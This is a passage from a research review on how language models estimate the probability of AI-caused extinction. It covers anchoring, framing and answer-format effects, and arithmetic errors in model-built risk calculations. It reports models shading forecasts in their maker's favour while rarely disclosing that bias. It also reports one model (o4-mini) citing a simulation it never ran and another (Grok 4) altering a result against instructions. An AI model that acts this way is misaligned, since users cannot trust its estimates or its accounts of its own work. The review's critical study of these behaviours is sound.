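Neither measure has done well in forecasting, which is closer to the question about extinction. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) asked six small models Metaculus questions before and after showing them a relevant news story. With either measure, the models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the human forecasters' in at most 35% of cases, counting "no change" as a direction.

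Yuan and colleagues found that neither measure was clearly better. Their token-based measure averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it depended partly on how predictable the wording was. That makes the comparison a weak test of how useful token probabilities could be for forecasting.

### Why nobody can run this test on extinction

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that for each case, a calibration test needs a confidence score and a judgment of whether the output was correct. A p(doom) provides only the score. Kauk's question has no deadline, so humanity's survival to any given year would not show that the answer is no. If the answer were yes because humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be left to judge whether the output was correct.

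Even with a deadline, a single outcome can't show whether a forecast is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If humanity survives, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, where lower is better. A forecast of zero would score best, however great the danger really was. A researcher would need close to 200 independent cases to tell a true rate of 5% from one of 10%, but has only one humanity to observe.

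A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 can eventually be checked if people agree on what counts as AGI, but it too is a single case.

Yuan and colleagues scored models against the combined forecast of many people instead of waiting for outcomes, reasoning that this forecast is a reasonable estimate given what people know at the time. For extinction, a model's score would depend on which people the researcher chose, because an answer of 10% is twice the AI researchers' median and 26 times the superforecasters'.

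The remaining option is to test a model on questions that have answers and assume that its calibration carries over to extinction. The evidence is discouraging even for changes much smaller than the one from trivia to extinction. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly. On mathematics and programming, those predictions still helped to separate questions the models could answer from ones they couldn't, but the percentages were poorly calibrated. Kim and Kang found that even a correction for the same questions stopped working when the text before the answer changed.

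## How a number in the prompt pulls the answer

A prompt often contains a number before it asks for an estimate. A user may mention that a famous researcher puts the risk at 50%, or ask whether the risk is above 1%, before asking for the model's own estimate. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward such a number, even when the number is irrelevant.

In a classic 1974 demonstration with human participants, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65.

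### When a model should use the number

Some numbers have no connection with the question, as in "The slot machine stopped on 50." A model should ignore them.

A comparison question first asks whether the risk is higher or lower than 50%, then asks for an estimate. People seldom ask whether something is above a figure they consider absurd, so a model could reasonably treat the 50% as weak evidence, even though the question contains no claim about the risk.

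A cited expert estimate is different, because a reasonable forecaster should use it. How far the answer should move depends on whether the estimate adds anything to what the forecaster already knows. A model that learned the AI researchers' median of 5% in training gets no new evidence when a user quotes it, so a large shift towards 5% would mean counting the survey twice.

The estimate also has to be about the same event. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, Metaculus users gave a mean probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. That figure covers every cause, and AI accounts for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. A model that moved its estimate of the AI risk to 5% because of this figure would be using it wrongly.

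Experiments don't always distinguish these cases. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou, 2024) uses a prompt that describes the hints as ones that "may or may not be relevant". A model that follows such a hint may be making a sensible guess about what the user intended.

### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers put the same question to a model many times with a low anchor and many times with a high one. The anchoring index is

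(median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Take an invented model that answers the extinction question after anchors of 1% and 50%:

| How the number appears | Median after 1% | Median after 50% | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a slot machine | 8% | 12% | 4/49 = 0.08 |
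| In a "higher or lower" question | 6% | 18% | 12/49 = 0.24 |
| As an expert panel's estimate | 3% | 30% | 27/49 = 0.55 |

The first index should be zero. The last has no single correct value, because it depends on how much information the panel has that the model lacks.

The index doesn't show how much each anchor moved the answer. If this model answers 10% without an anchor, the 1% anchor lowered its answer by 4 points and the 50% anchor raised it by 8. If it answers 18% without an anchor, the 1% anchor caused the whole difference. A study therefore also needs to ask the question without an anchor.

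The index can also understate anchoring when probabilities are small. A shift from 1% to 5% gives 0.08, the same as a shift from 8% to 12%, although it multiplies the stated risk by five. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses logarithms of the answers and anchors instead. On that scale, the shift from 8% to 12% gives ln(12/8) / ln(50/1) = 0.10, and the shift from 1% to 5% gives 0.41. The logarithmic version suits estimates of extinction risk better, since much of the disagreement is between figures such as 0.38% and 5%.

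### Eleven models and a hundred questions

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1, one of the 11, drafted the questions, and people checked them. In 60 of them, the model had to make a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then give the number. In the other 40, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. The team generally asked each version of a question 100 times.

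They counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference between the two groups' answers was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. Studies of people usually find an index of 0.4 to 0.6. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answer without the number.

| Model | Average index (comparisons) | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
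|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

Irrelevant numbers affected larger models much less than small ones, but comparison questions still affected about a third of the best models' answers. We would expect this if the models used the comparison as a hint, though the study can't show that they did.

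Both measures probably overstate anchoring somewhat. Huang and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift, so an answer that moved away from the anchor counted the same as one that moved towards it. Random variation between replies also raises an average of absolute changes.

### The United Nations question

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined token probabilities instead of sampled replies in six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The prompt gave an irrelevant number from a roulette wheel, asked whether the percentage of UN members that are African was larger or smaller than that number, and then asked for a best guess.

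Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the 101 probabilities to sum to 100%, and used them as weights to average the answers. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised this average in all six models, with increases ranging from 5 points in GPT-2 to 63 points in Llama 2 7B.

The main results leave out the African question because the models might have read about the famous experiment. They come from five similar questions, such as ones about Asian or French-speaking countries. Each question was asked with anchors of 10 and 65 and with a second pair, also 55 points apart. The higher anchor produced the higher mean answer in 58 of the 60 combinations of model, question and anchor pair.

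With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was 7.17 points, compared with 20 for people in the original experiment. Dividing each shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of about 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people. The comparison is rough because the people answered a different question.

The median also doesn't show some extreme results. After a high anchor, Llama 2 7B's mean was within 6 points of the anchor on every question. It seems to have largely copied the number instead of adjusting its own estimate. After low anchors, its means ranged from near 0% to 78%, so copying doesn't explain all of its answers.

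Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the token probabilities, by removing parts of the prompt in every combination. In GPT-Neo 125M, the high anchor usually raised the mean estimate but contributed less than the low one. These results are compatible because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers, which can fall even while probability moves from low answers to high ones.

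### Following the anchor through the network

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) examined how an irrelevant number affects the calculation inside a model. It tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after post-training.

The team turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens and was otherwise identical.

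In all four models, each anchor moved the average answer toward itself. In the post-trained Qwen model, the low anchor lowered the average by 14% of the range of options and the high anchor raised it by 20%. Since the options roughly span the gap between the anchors, this corresponds to an anchoring index of about 0.34. The index for the post-trained Llama model was about 0.09.

To find the pathway, Owusu and colleagues treated the model as a network of connected components. They measured how far the correct option's score exceeded the anchor option's, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in that gap. They then ran the control prompt, kept the highest-ranked connections as they were, and replaced all other internal values with those from the anchored prompt. If the selected connections carry the anchor's influence, keeping them free of the anchor should restore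 the original gap.

Small sets of connections restored most of the gap. On a summary score where 1 means that even small sets restore all of it, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that selected whole components scored at most 0.71. The number's influence therefore seems to travel through particular connections rather than a few "biased" components.

Low and high anchors affected the answer through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections selected with one type of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Post-training changed the top connections more than switching between low and high anchors did. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections found in the original Qwen model restored 92% of its gap, but those found in the post-trained version restored only 29% of that gap.

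A fix might therefore work for both low and high anchors but stop working after the developer trains the model further. Owusu and colleagues did not test a fix.

### Which remedies helped

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies for anchoring on two small models. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which the answer was anchored. One percentage point is roughly one question.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
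|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Adding background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Asking the model to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Two-stage reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The only large improvement came from two-stage reasoning, in which the model first set a standard for its own thinking and then answered. It cut Llama's share by 10 points but did not help Qwen overall. On comparison questions, it lowered the share from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 35% for Qwen. On questions with irrelevant numbers, it raised the share from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen.

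Huang and colleagues also tested choosing tokens by comparing an early layer of the network with the last one. The best result was a 2-point reduction for Qwen, and the method made Llama slightly worse.

Reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring in the study, but they were also among the largest models, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. According to Jhang, Lou found that anchoring in stronger GPT models persisted even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the hint.

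Jhang tested another remedy on newer models by asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. The test used 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times above and below the truth, and presented the same numbers either as random or as coming from a reliable source. When the numbers were presented as random, the remedy helped Qwen3 8B, lowering its logarithmic index from 0.95 to 0.34, but harmed gpt-oss-120b, raising its index from 0.04 to 0.20.

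GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices for random numbers even without the remedy. This is encouraging, but GPT-6.1 Sol answered many of the questions correctly in a trial round, and a model that can answer a question doesn't need an anchor. The result may not carry over to the probability of extinction, which nobody knows.

### The missing test on catastrophe and AGI

No one seems to have published an anchoring test on the probability of catastrophe or the date of AGI. Kauk used a single prompt that contained no estimate of the risk. In their 2024 survey, Davide and colleagues gave the models a starting probability of 1% for AGI but tried no other figure, so the effect of the 1% is unknown.

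Results on factual questions may not carry over to questions about extinction. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident in their answers and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not those answers were accurate. How far an anchor moves a model's estimate would then depend on how firmly the model holds its usual answer.

A useful test would keep the event and deadline fixed and vary the size of the number and whether it is presented as random, as part of a comparison or as an expert estimate. The test should include a control prompt without the number and run each model with reasoning on and off. For AGI dates, the anchors would be years, such as 2030 and 2080. A year is harder to make irrelevant, because any mention of 2080 may suggest the period the user has in mind.

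The test should also check numbers that researchers include in the prompt for other reasons. For example, Kauk's prompt asked for a 90% interval. Asking for an 80% interval instead should not change the best estimate.

Testing 20 models for anchoring would cost only about $90 at the average price of a call in Kauk's survey. Repeated answers from a typical model in that survey have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a test needs about 63 replies per version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift. Two anchors, each presented in three ways, plus a control make seven versions, or 441 replies per model at one reasoning setting.

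### Anchors learned in training

Widely published figures might anchor a model's answer even when the prompt contains no number. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk have put the probability of AI catastrophe at about 10–25% in interviews, so "10%" probably appears many times in models' training data.

Calling the effect of a figure learned in training "anchoring" stretches the term. A number in the prompt pulls an estimate away from what the model would otherwise have said, and a researcher can measure the pull by removing the number. A figure learned in training is part of what the model would otherwise have said. It affects the answer to the control prompt too, so the anchoring index can't detect it. Owusu and colleagues' method couldn't trace it in the same way either, because the prompt contains no number to replace with Xs.

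A number in one person's prompt affects that person's answer, so different users' anchors may partly cancel out in an average. But a figure the model learned in training would push everyone's answers in the same direction, and asking the question more often would not remove the error.

Learning from published estimates may be reasonable, since some of them contain evidence. It becomes a bias like anchoring if the model stays close to a familiar figure when the question calls for a different one. Researchers could test for this without retraining the model by asking about events that clearly differ in probability, such as extinction within ten years and extinction at any time. If the model answered about 10% to both, the familiar figure would be a likely explanation.

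## How wording and answer format change the estimate

A prompt that contains no numbers can still change a model's estimate. The user might ask about survival instead of extinction, ask for a calculation, offer a list of possible answers, or mention a company. A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change in the prompt that should not matter.

Some changes in wording should affect the estimate because they change the event being estimated. "Extinction or permanent disempowerment" covers more outcomes than "extinction", so a model should give it at least as high a probability. Many comparisons use prompts that differ in both the event and the wording, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

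### Asking about the opposite outcome

If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the probability of no catastrophe is 90%. A model that is asked for each probability separately may give numbers that don't add up to 100%.

*OptimismBench* tests for this with 60 scenarios about such things as exams, exercise routines, small businesses and public policy. In one, a student who has attended most classes is preparing for a final exam. One prompt asks for the probability that the student passes, and another asks for the probability that the student does not pass. The benchmark scores each pair of answers, in percent, as

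Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

The part in brackets is the probability of the good outcome implied by the model's answer about the bad outcome. In the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave 72% for passing and 20% for not passing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8.

Each of 16 models answered every question at least five times. Fourteen had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 despite its answers about the exam.

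When a scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the average Skew was zero for every model, so the models can evidently subtract from 100. The mismatch appears when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

*OptimismBench* calls a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic, but the formula doesn't justify those names. Without the brackets, it reads

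Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

Skew measures only whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100. Swapping the good and bad outcomes doesn't change it, so it can't be used to tell which outcome a model rates as more likely. The benchmark's abstract gives the example of a model that rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. Most people would call that model optimistic, but its Skew is −15 because the two answers add up to 85.

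The benchmark's breakdown for six models in a smaller pilot shows the problem more clearly. The middle columns give the average chance of a good outcome, first from the question that asks about it directly and then from the question about the bad outcome.

| Model | Skew | Good outcome, asked directly | Good outcome, implied | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +13.1 | 57.3% | 44.2% | 51% |
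| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 | 54.2% | 44.5% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 49.8% | 43.6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.0 | 53.8% | 48.8% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.8 | 48.1% | 44.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 43.4% | 51.1% | 47% |

The benchmark is better evidence of a framing effect than of optimism. Most models gave a higher estimate for whichever outcome the question named, while the two larger Claude models gave a lower one. The midpoint estimates for all six models are within about five points of one another, and the "optimistic" Gemini 3.1 Pro's midpoint for good outcomes is slightly lower than that of the "pessimistic" Claude Sonnet 4.6.

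Now take an invented model that puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the probability of no catastrophe at 80%. Its Skew is

80 − (100 − 10) = −10

A researcher will report a 10% risk if they ask this model about catastrophe and a 20% risk if they ask about the absence of catastrophe. This ten-point gap doubles the estimated risk, though it would be modest for an estimate near 50%.

The benchmark's averages don't apply directly to catastrophe. Its scenarios are ones for which reasonable estimates run from 20% to 80%, so it doesn't test rare events. Errors also can't be as large near the ends of the scale. If a model puts catastrophe at 10%, a Skew of +16.6 would require it to put no catastrophe at 106.6%.

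Models might be more consistent about catastrophe than about exams. If a model gives 10% because the figure is familiar, it may subtract that from 100 when the question is about survival, as the models did when a scenario stated the rate. Kauk's survey covered only catastrophe, so it can't show whether this happens. Repeating it with a question about survival would cost about another $35.

Post-training strongly affects how consistent the two answers are. *OptimismBench* compared 11 models before and after post-training. Skew fell in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The fall made Qwen3 14B's answers almost perfectly consistent on average (from +16.1 to −0.1) but made Qwen3 1.7B's less consistent (from −12.4 to −21.4). Since Skew doesn't measure which outcome a model favours, these results don't show that post-training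 makes a model more hopeful or gloomy.

Some other changes of wording made little difference. Replacing "a person" with "you" or "a close friend" moved the results by less than two points in the models the benchmark tested. Language also mattered less than the choice of model. Across 17 models and six languages, the standard deviation of Skew was 7.2 points between models answering in the same language and 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Mistral Small was an exception, with a Skew of +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

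These results are only weak evidence that Kauk's catastrophe survey would get similar answers in other languages. If a model's P(good) were ten points lower in another language and its P(bad) ten points higher, its Skew would be the same, even though its forecast would be much more pessimistic.

Adding a sentence of context had a larger effect. Estimates given after a favourable sentence and after an unfavourable one differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the sentences contained evidence, such as whether a startup's founder had ten years of experience or none, so a good forecaster would have changed their estimate too. Likewise, when a user mentions an AI race before asking about extinction, the model should take the race into account if it hadn't already.

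A pilot with seven models replaced probabilities with other ratings from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4's Skew was −37.4 when it rated how strongly it would recommend acting and not acting, and +21.1 when it rated the significance of the opportunities and the risks. These figures are harder to interpret because the two ratings need not add up to 100. For example, an opportunity and a risk can both be very significant. Likewise, a rating of 80 out of 100 for the seriousness of extinction is not a probability of 80%.

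### Asking for a calculation

A Roundtable poll asked models for their own reasoning about AI catastrophe, and Opper summarised the answers as 10–20%. Opper reported a median of 21%, with answers from about 1% to 64%, for another poll that told them to build a mathematical model.

Most of the calculations multiplied a series of guesses together, which magnifies small differences in the guesses. In the second poll, GLM 5's answer was 4.2% and Qwen3.7 Plus's was 60.6%.

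| Step | GLM 5 | Qwen3.7 Plus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 70% | 85% | 1.2 |
| Superintelligence follows within ten years | 40% | No such step | 2.5 |
| The AI's goals conflict with human values | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| The conflict leads to catastrophe | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Result | 4.2% | 60.6% | 14.4 |

The estimates for any single step differ by at most a factor of 2.5, but the final results differ by a factor of 14. Qwen left out the second step, which raised its result relative to GLM's as much as their disagreement about the AI's goals did. GLM 5 would have reached 10.5% without that step.

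The number of steps shouldn't affect the answer, but it easily does. Four steps at 80% each multiply to 41%, and eight multiply to 17%. If one 80% step is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 89%, so that their product is still 80%. A model that gives both 80% lowers its estimate just by describing the same route in more detail.

Multiplying also goes wrong when the steps depend on one another. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. If control is easy, each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing. If it is hard, each has an 80% chance. The average for each safeguard is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives

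0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The correct answer works out each case separately:

0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%

The first calculation gives half the true risk because it treats the three failures as unrelated. A correct calculation uses the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the first safeguard's failure suggests that control is hard, so the second is more likely to fail.

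A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Gemini 3 Flash Preview included a second route, in which people misuse an AI that has the right goals or it causes an accident. Its calculation was

0.8 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 56%

Without the second route, it would have been 43%.

The median was higher in the poll that required a calculation, even though long chains, related steps and missing routes all make a calculated estimate too low. This may be partly because several models used short chains and high guesses. Hermes 4, o4-mini and Qwen3.7 Plus each multiplied three numbers, none below 40%. The second prompt also banned other people's estimates, so the required calculation was not the only difference between the polls. Nemotron 3 Ultra also multiplied three guesses to reach 25% in the first poll, which did not require a calculation.

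The arithmetic error behind the 1% from GPT-5.5 pro is easy to trace. Its reply treated catastrophe as a danger that grows with the computing power available for AI. It added up the danger over 30 years with the formula

H = h × C₀ × pₐ × pₑ × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

and converted the total to a probability with P = 1 − e^(−H). The danger per unit of computing power, h, was 10⁻⁹, and the initial computing power, C₀, was 10⁶ units. The chance of failing to align the AI, pₐ, was 5%, and the chance that such a failure would be catastrophic, pₑ, was 20%. Computing power grew at a rate r of 0.30 a year, and T was 30 years. These inputs give

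H = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.05 × 0.20 × (e⁹ − 1) / 0.30 ≈ 0.27

P = 1 − e^(−0.27) ≈ 24%

The reply put H at about 0.01 and reported 1%. It then changed one input at a time to see how much each one affected the result, and those figures were wrong too.

| Inputs | Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 1% | 24% |
| Growth rate of 0.25 instead of 0.30 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 10% chance of failing to align the AI | 2% | 42% |
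| Ten times the danger per unit of computing power | 9% | 93% |

The reply called its figure "deliberately modest". With the arithmetic corrected, the same model can produce almost any answer, depending on its made-up inputs, so the 24% is no better a forecast than the 1%.

Grok 4 calculated a risk of 7.8%, then added a "small" term that raised its answer to 12%, although the prompt had told the models not to modify their results afterwards. The added term was more than half the size of the calculated risk, and the reply doesn't show where it came from. Grok 4 had answered 10% to the plainer wording, so the calculation made little difference to what it reported.

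Partway through its calculation, DeepSeek R1 replaced the 37.5% it had worked out for its last factor with 50% "for simplicity", which raised its answer from 10% to 14%. o4-mini attributed one of its inputs to a simulation in which 60% of the runs ended in disaster, but the reply contains no sign that the model ran one.

A calculation is still worth asking for, because a reader can check it and see which guesses matter most. Unless the reader checks the calculation, a figure with equations behind it may look more trustworthy than a bare "10%" without deserving more trust.

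### Changing the answer options

A list of options can also affect the answer, as it seems to have in the polls about AGI dates. Four models took part in two Roundtable exercises about catastrophe. In Opper's *What is your p(doom)*, they chose from eight bands ranging from "<1%" to ">99%". In the debate Opper recorded about AI ending humanity, they chose from eight single figures, including 3%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

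| Model | Choice of bands | Choice of single figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26–50% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26–50% | 10%, after first choosing 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1–10% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1–10% | 10% |

The poll with bands also covered a broader outcome, extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the debate covered only the end of humanity. Claude Opus 4.6 could give 10% to extinction and 30% to the broader outcome without contradiction, if it gave a 20% chance to people surviving but permanently losing power.

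Claude's explanations make that reading hard to accept. In the debate, it supported 10% by citing surveys of AI researchers, but the survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. It also contradicted itself about how much evidence a high estimate needs, each time in favor of the answer it was giving. In the poll, it wrote that an estimate below 25% "requires more confidence in our ability to solve alignment than is warranted". In the debate, it wrote that moving up to 25% would require strong evidence that alignment was probably unsolvable.

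Kimi K2.5 first chose 25% in the debate, just below the band it had chosen in the poll, then moved to 10% after reading the other models' arguments about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast gave consistent answers in the poll and the debate.

These are single replies, but the answer options may have contributed to the difference. The 26% to 50% band covers 25 whole-number answers and the 1% to 10% band covers ten, so a model whose answers vary widely is more likely to fall in the wider band. A proper test would keep the event the same, stop the models from seeing one another's answers, and repeat each version many times with different band boundaries.

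People's estimates can be extremely sensitive to the answer format. Alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the institute later asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

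The follow-up asked for odds instead of a percentage, and also showed people ten examples of known probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The examples may have anchored their answers. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so each format suggests a range of sensible answers. Another thought the long list of rare events was the more likely cause.

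None of the follow-up's respondents took part as tournament experts or superforecasters, who may be less sensitive to format because many of them had settled views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate hardly moved either group. People whose views change so little after that much argument might also give similar estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages, but resisting argument is different from being unaffected by format.

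It is unclear whether language models would behave like the graduates. A model that recalls "10%" can easily convert it to "1 in 10", which a person with no ready figure can't do. But the list of rare events could lower the model's answer too. Researchers could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the list with four prompts, asking for a percentage or for odds, each with and without the list. Kauk's median of 10% comes from only one of the possible formats.

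### Naming a company with a stake in the answer

The company that made a model has an interest in some of its answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues used two forecasting questions to test whether mentioning that company changes a model's answer.

In the first test, AI Bubble, a user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In the second, AGI Tweet, the user quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of large language models, and asks how likely it is that language models will lead to AGI by 2035. The post tags an AI company, but the user specifies that any company's success would count.

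The team varied only the company named in the question, using Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. They worded each question in three ways and collected 1,000 answers from each of six models for every combination of wording and company. They compared each model's answers to questions naming its own maker with its answers to questions naming the other five companies. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

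| Model | Bubble bursts | Language models lead to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

A lower chance of a crash and a higher chance of AGI are both good news for an AI company. By that standard, the Claude models' answers shifted in Anthropic's favour in both tests and Gemini's shifted against Google, while the GPT models' averages hardly moved.

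The AI Bubble result may be partly reasonable, because a model may take the question to be about the investment, and some companies might survive a crash better than others. That explanation doesn't work for AGI Tweet, because the tag at the end of someone else's post has no bearing on whether any company will succeed.

The effect also depended heavily on the rest of the wording. In AGI Tweet, Gemini's shift was −9.7 points in the casual version and +0.4 in the formal one, while Claude Opus 4.7's was +6.0 and +1.4. The three versions also quoted different posts and tagged the company differently, so they differed in more than wording. A study that used only the casual version would have found a large bias against Google in Gemini's answers, though the formal version showed almost none.

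Betley and colleagues also checked what the models told the user. In AI Bubble, the Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning and replies, but they rarely said that it had affected the estimate. In AGI Tweet, they mostly didn't mention it. At most 3.2% of any model's reasoning texts in either test stated that its tie to the company had skewed the answer. Gemini's reasoning was more transparent in AI Bubble, where it often discussed Google's strengths and weaknesses, so a reader could see that the company's name had mattered.

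The findings on disclosure are less certain than those on the shifts, for two reasons. The team mostly saw summaries of the reasoning, because the companies don't release the full text. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by one of the companies whose models were tested, sorted the texts into categories. It also extracted the probabilities from the replies, but that task requires much less judgment.

The team infers from the pattern of answers that the shifts come from the models' values, such as a preference for the company that made them. The tests can't show whether the GPT models lack such a preference or have one and keep it out of their forecasts.

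Another of the team's experiments suggests that the stakes can affect an estimate even when no company is involved. The user asked for an estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. Money would go to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The team set the threshold at the model's usual median and tried the good cause on both sides, so an unaffected model's answers would fall on the good cause's side half the time. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

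Someone who promised to donate to AI safety research if a model's p(doom) was above 10% would set up much the same bet. The bias might be smaller in a consumer app, because adding the system prompt from Anthropic's app cut it by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Asking the models not to give a biased answer was less reliable, since it reduced the bias in Opus 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7.

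Nobody seems to have varied the company's name in a question about extinction. Kauk's prompt named no company, so an effect like the one Betley and colleagues measured could not have caused differences between its answers. But a model could favour its maker even when the prompt doesn't name it. If it did so in every reply, changing the name in the prompt would not reveal the bias, because there would be no unbiased reply to compare with. It is also unclear which estimate would favour the maker. A low one makes AI companies look less reckless, but Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, and a model that favoured the company might well give a similar estimate.

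## Whether the number expresses a belief

A model's estimate of the risk from AI can change with the wording, the answer options and the company named in the prompt. These changes may mean that the model has no view of the risk and writes whatever number suits the question, but they don't prove it. People's estimates also change with the answer format, sometimes far more than a model's, and this isn't usually taken to mean that people have no beliefs about the future.

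Kauk writes that "model outputs are not beliefs". People's words aren't beliefs either, but they can express a belief, hide it or get it wrong. A model that writes "10%" may therefore have no belief about extinction, or one that changes from one conversation to the next. Or it may have a steady belief and misreport it, like an employee who expects a project to fail but tells the boss it has a decent chance.

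### What would count as a credence

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and a language model can satisfy some of their accounts much more easily than others. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a simple behavioural standard, similar to one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. By this standard, a model that always answers "about 10%" believes that the risk is about 10%.

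*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers more demanding theories. Dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker hold that to believe it will rain is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it did rain. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also require an internal state that stands for the claim. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it covers suggest that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs.

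Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model's "10%" isn't a statement about humanity. Even if the model's words meant nothing, however, an internal state could still guide what it does.

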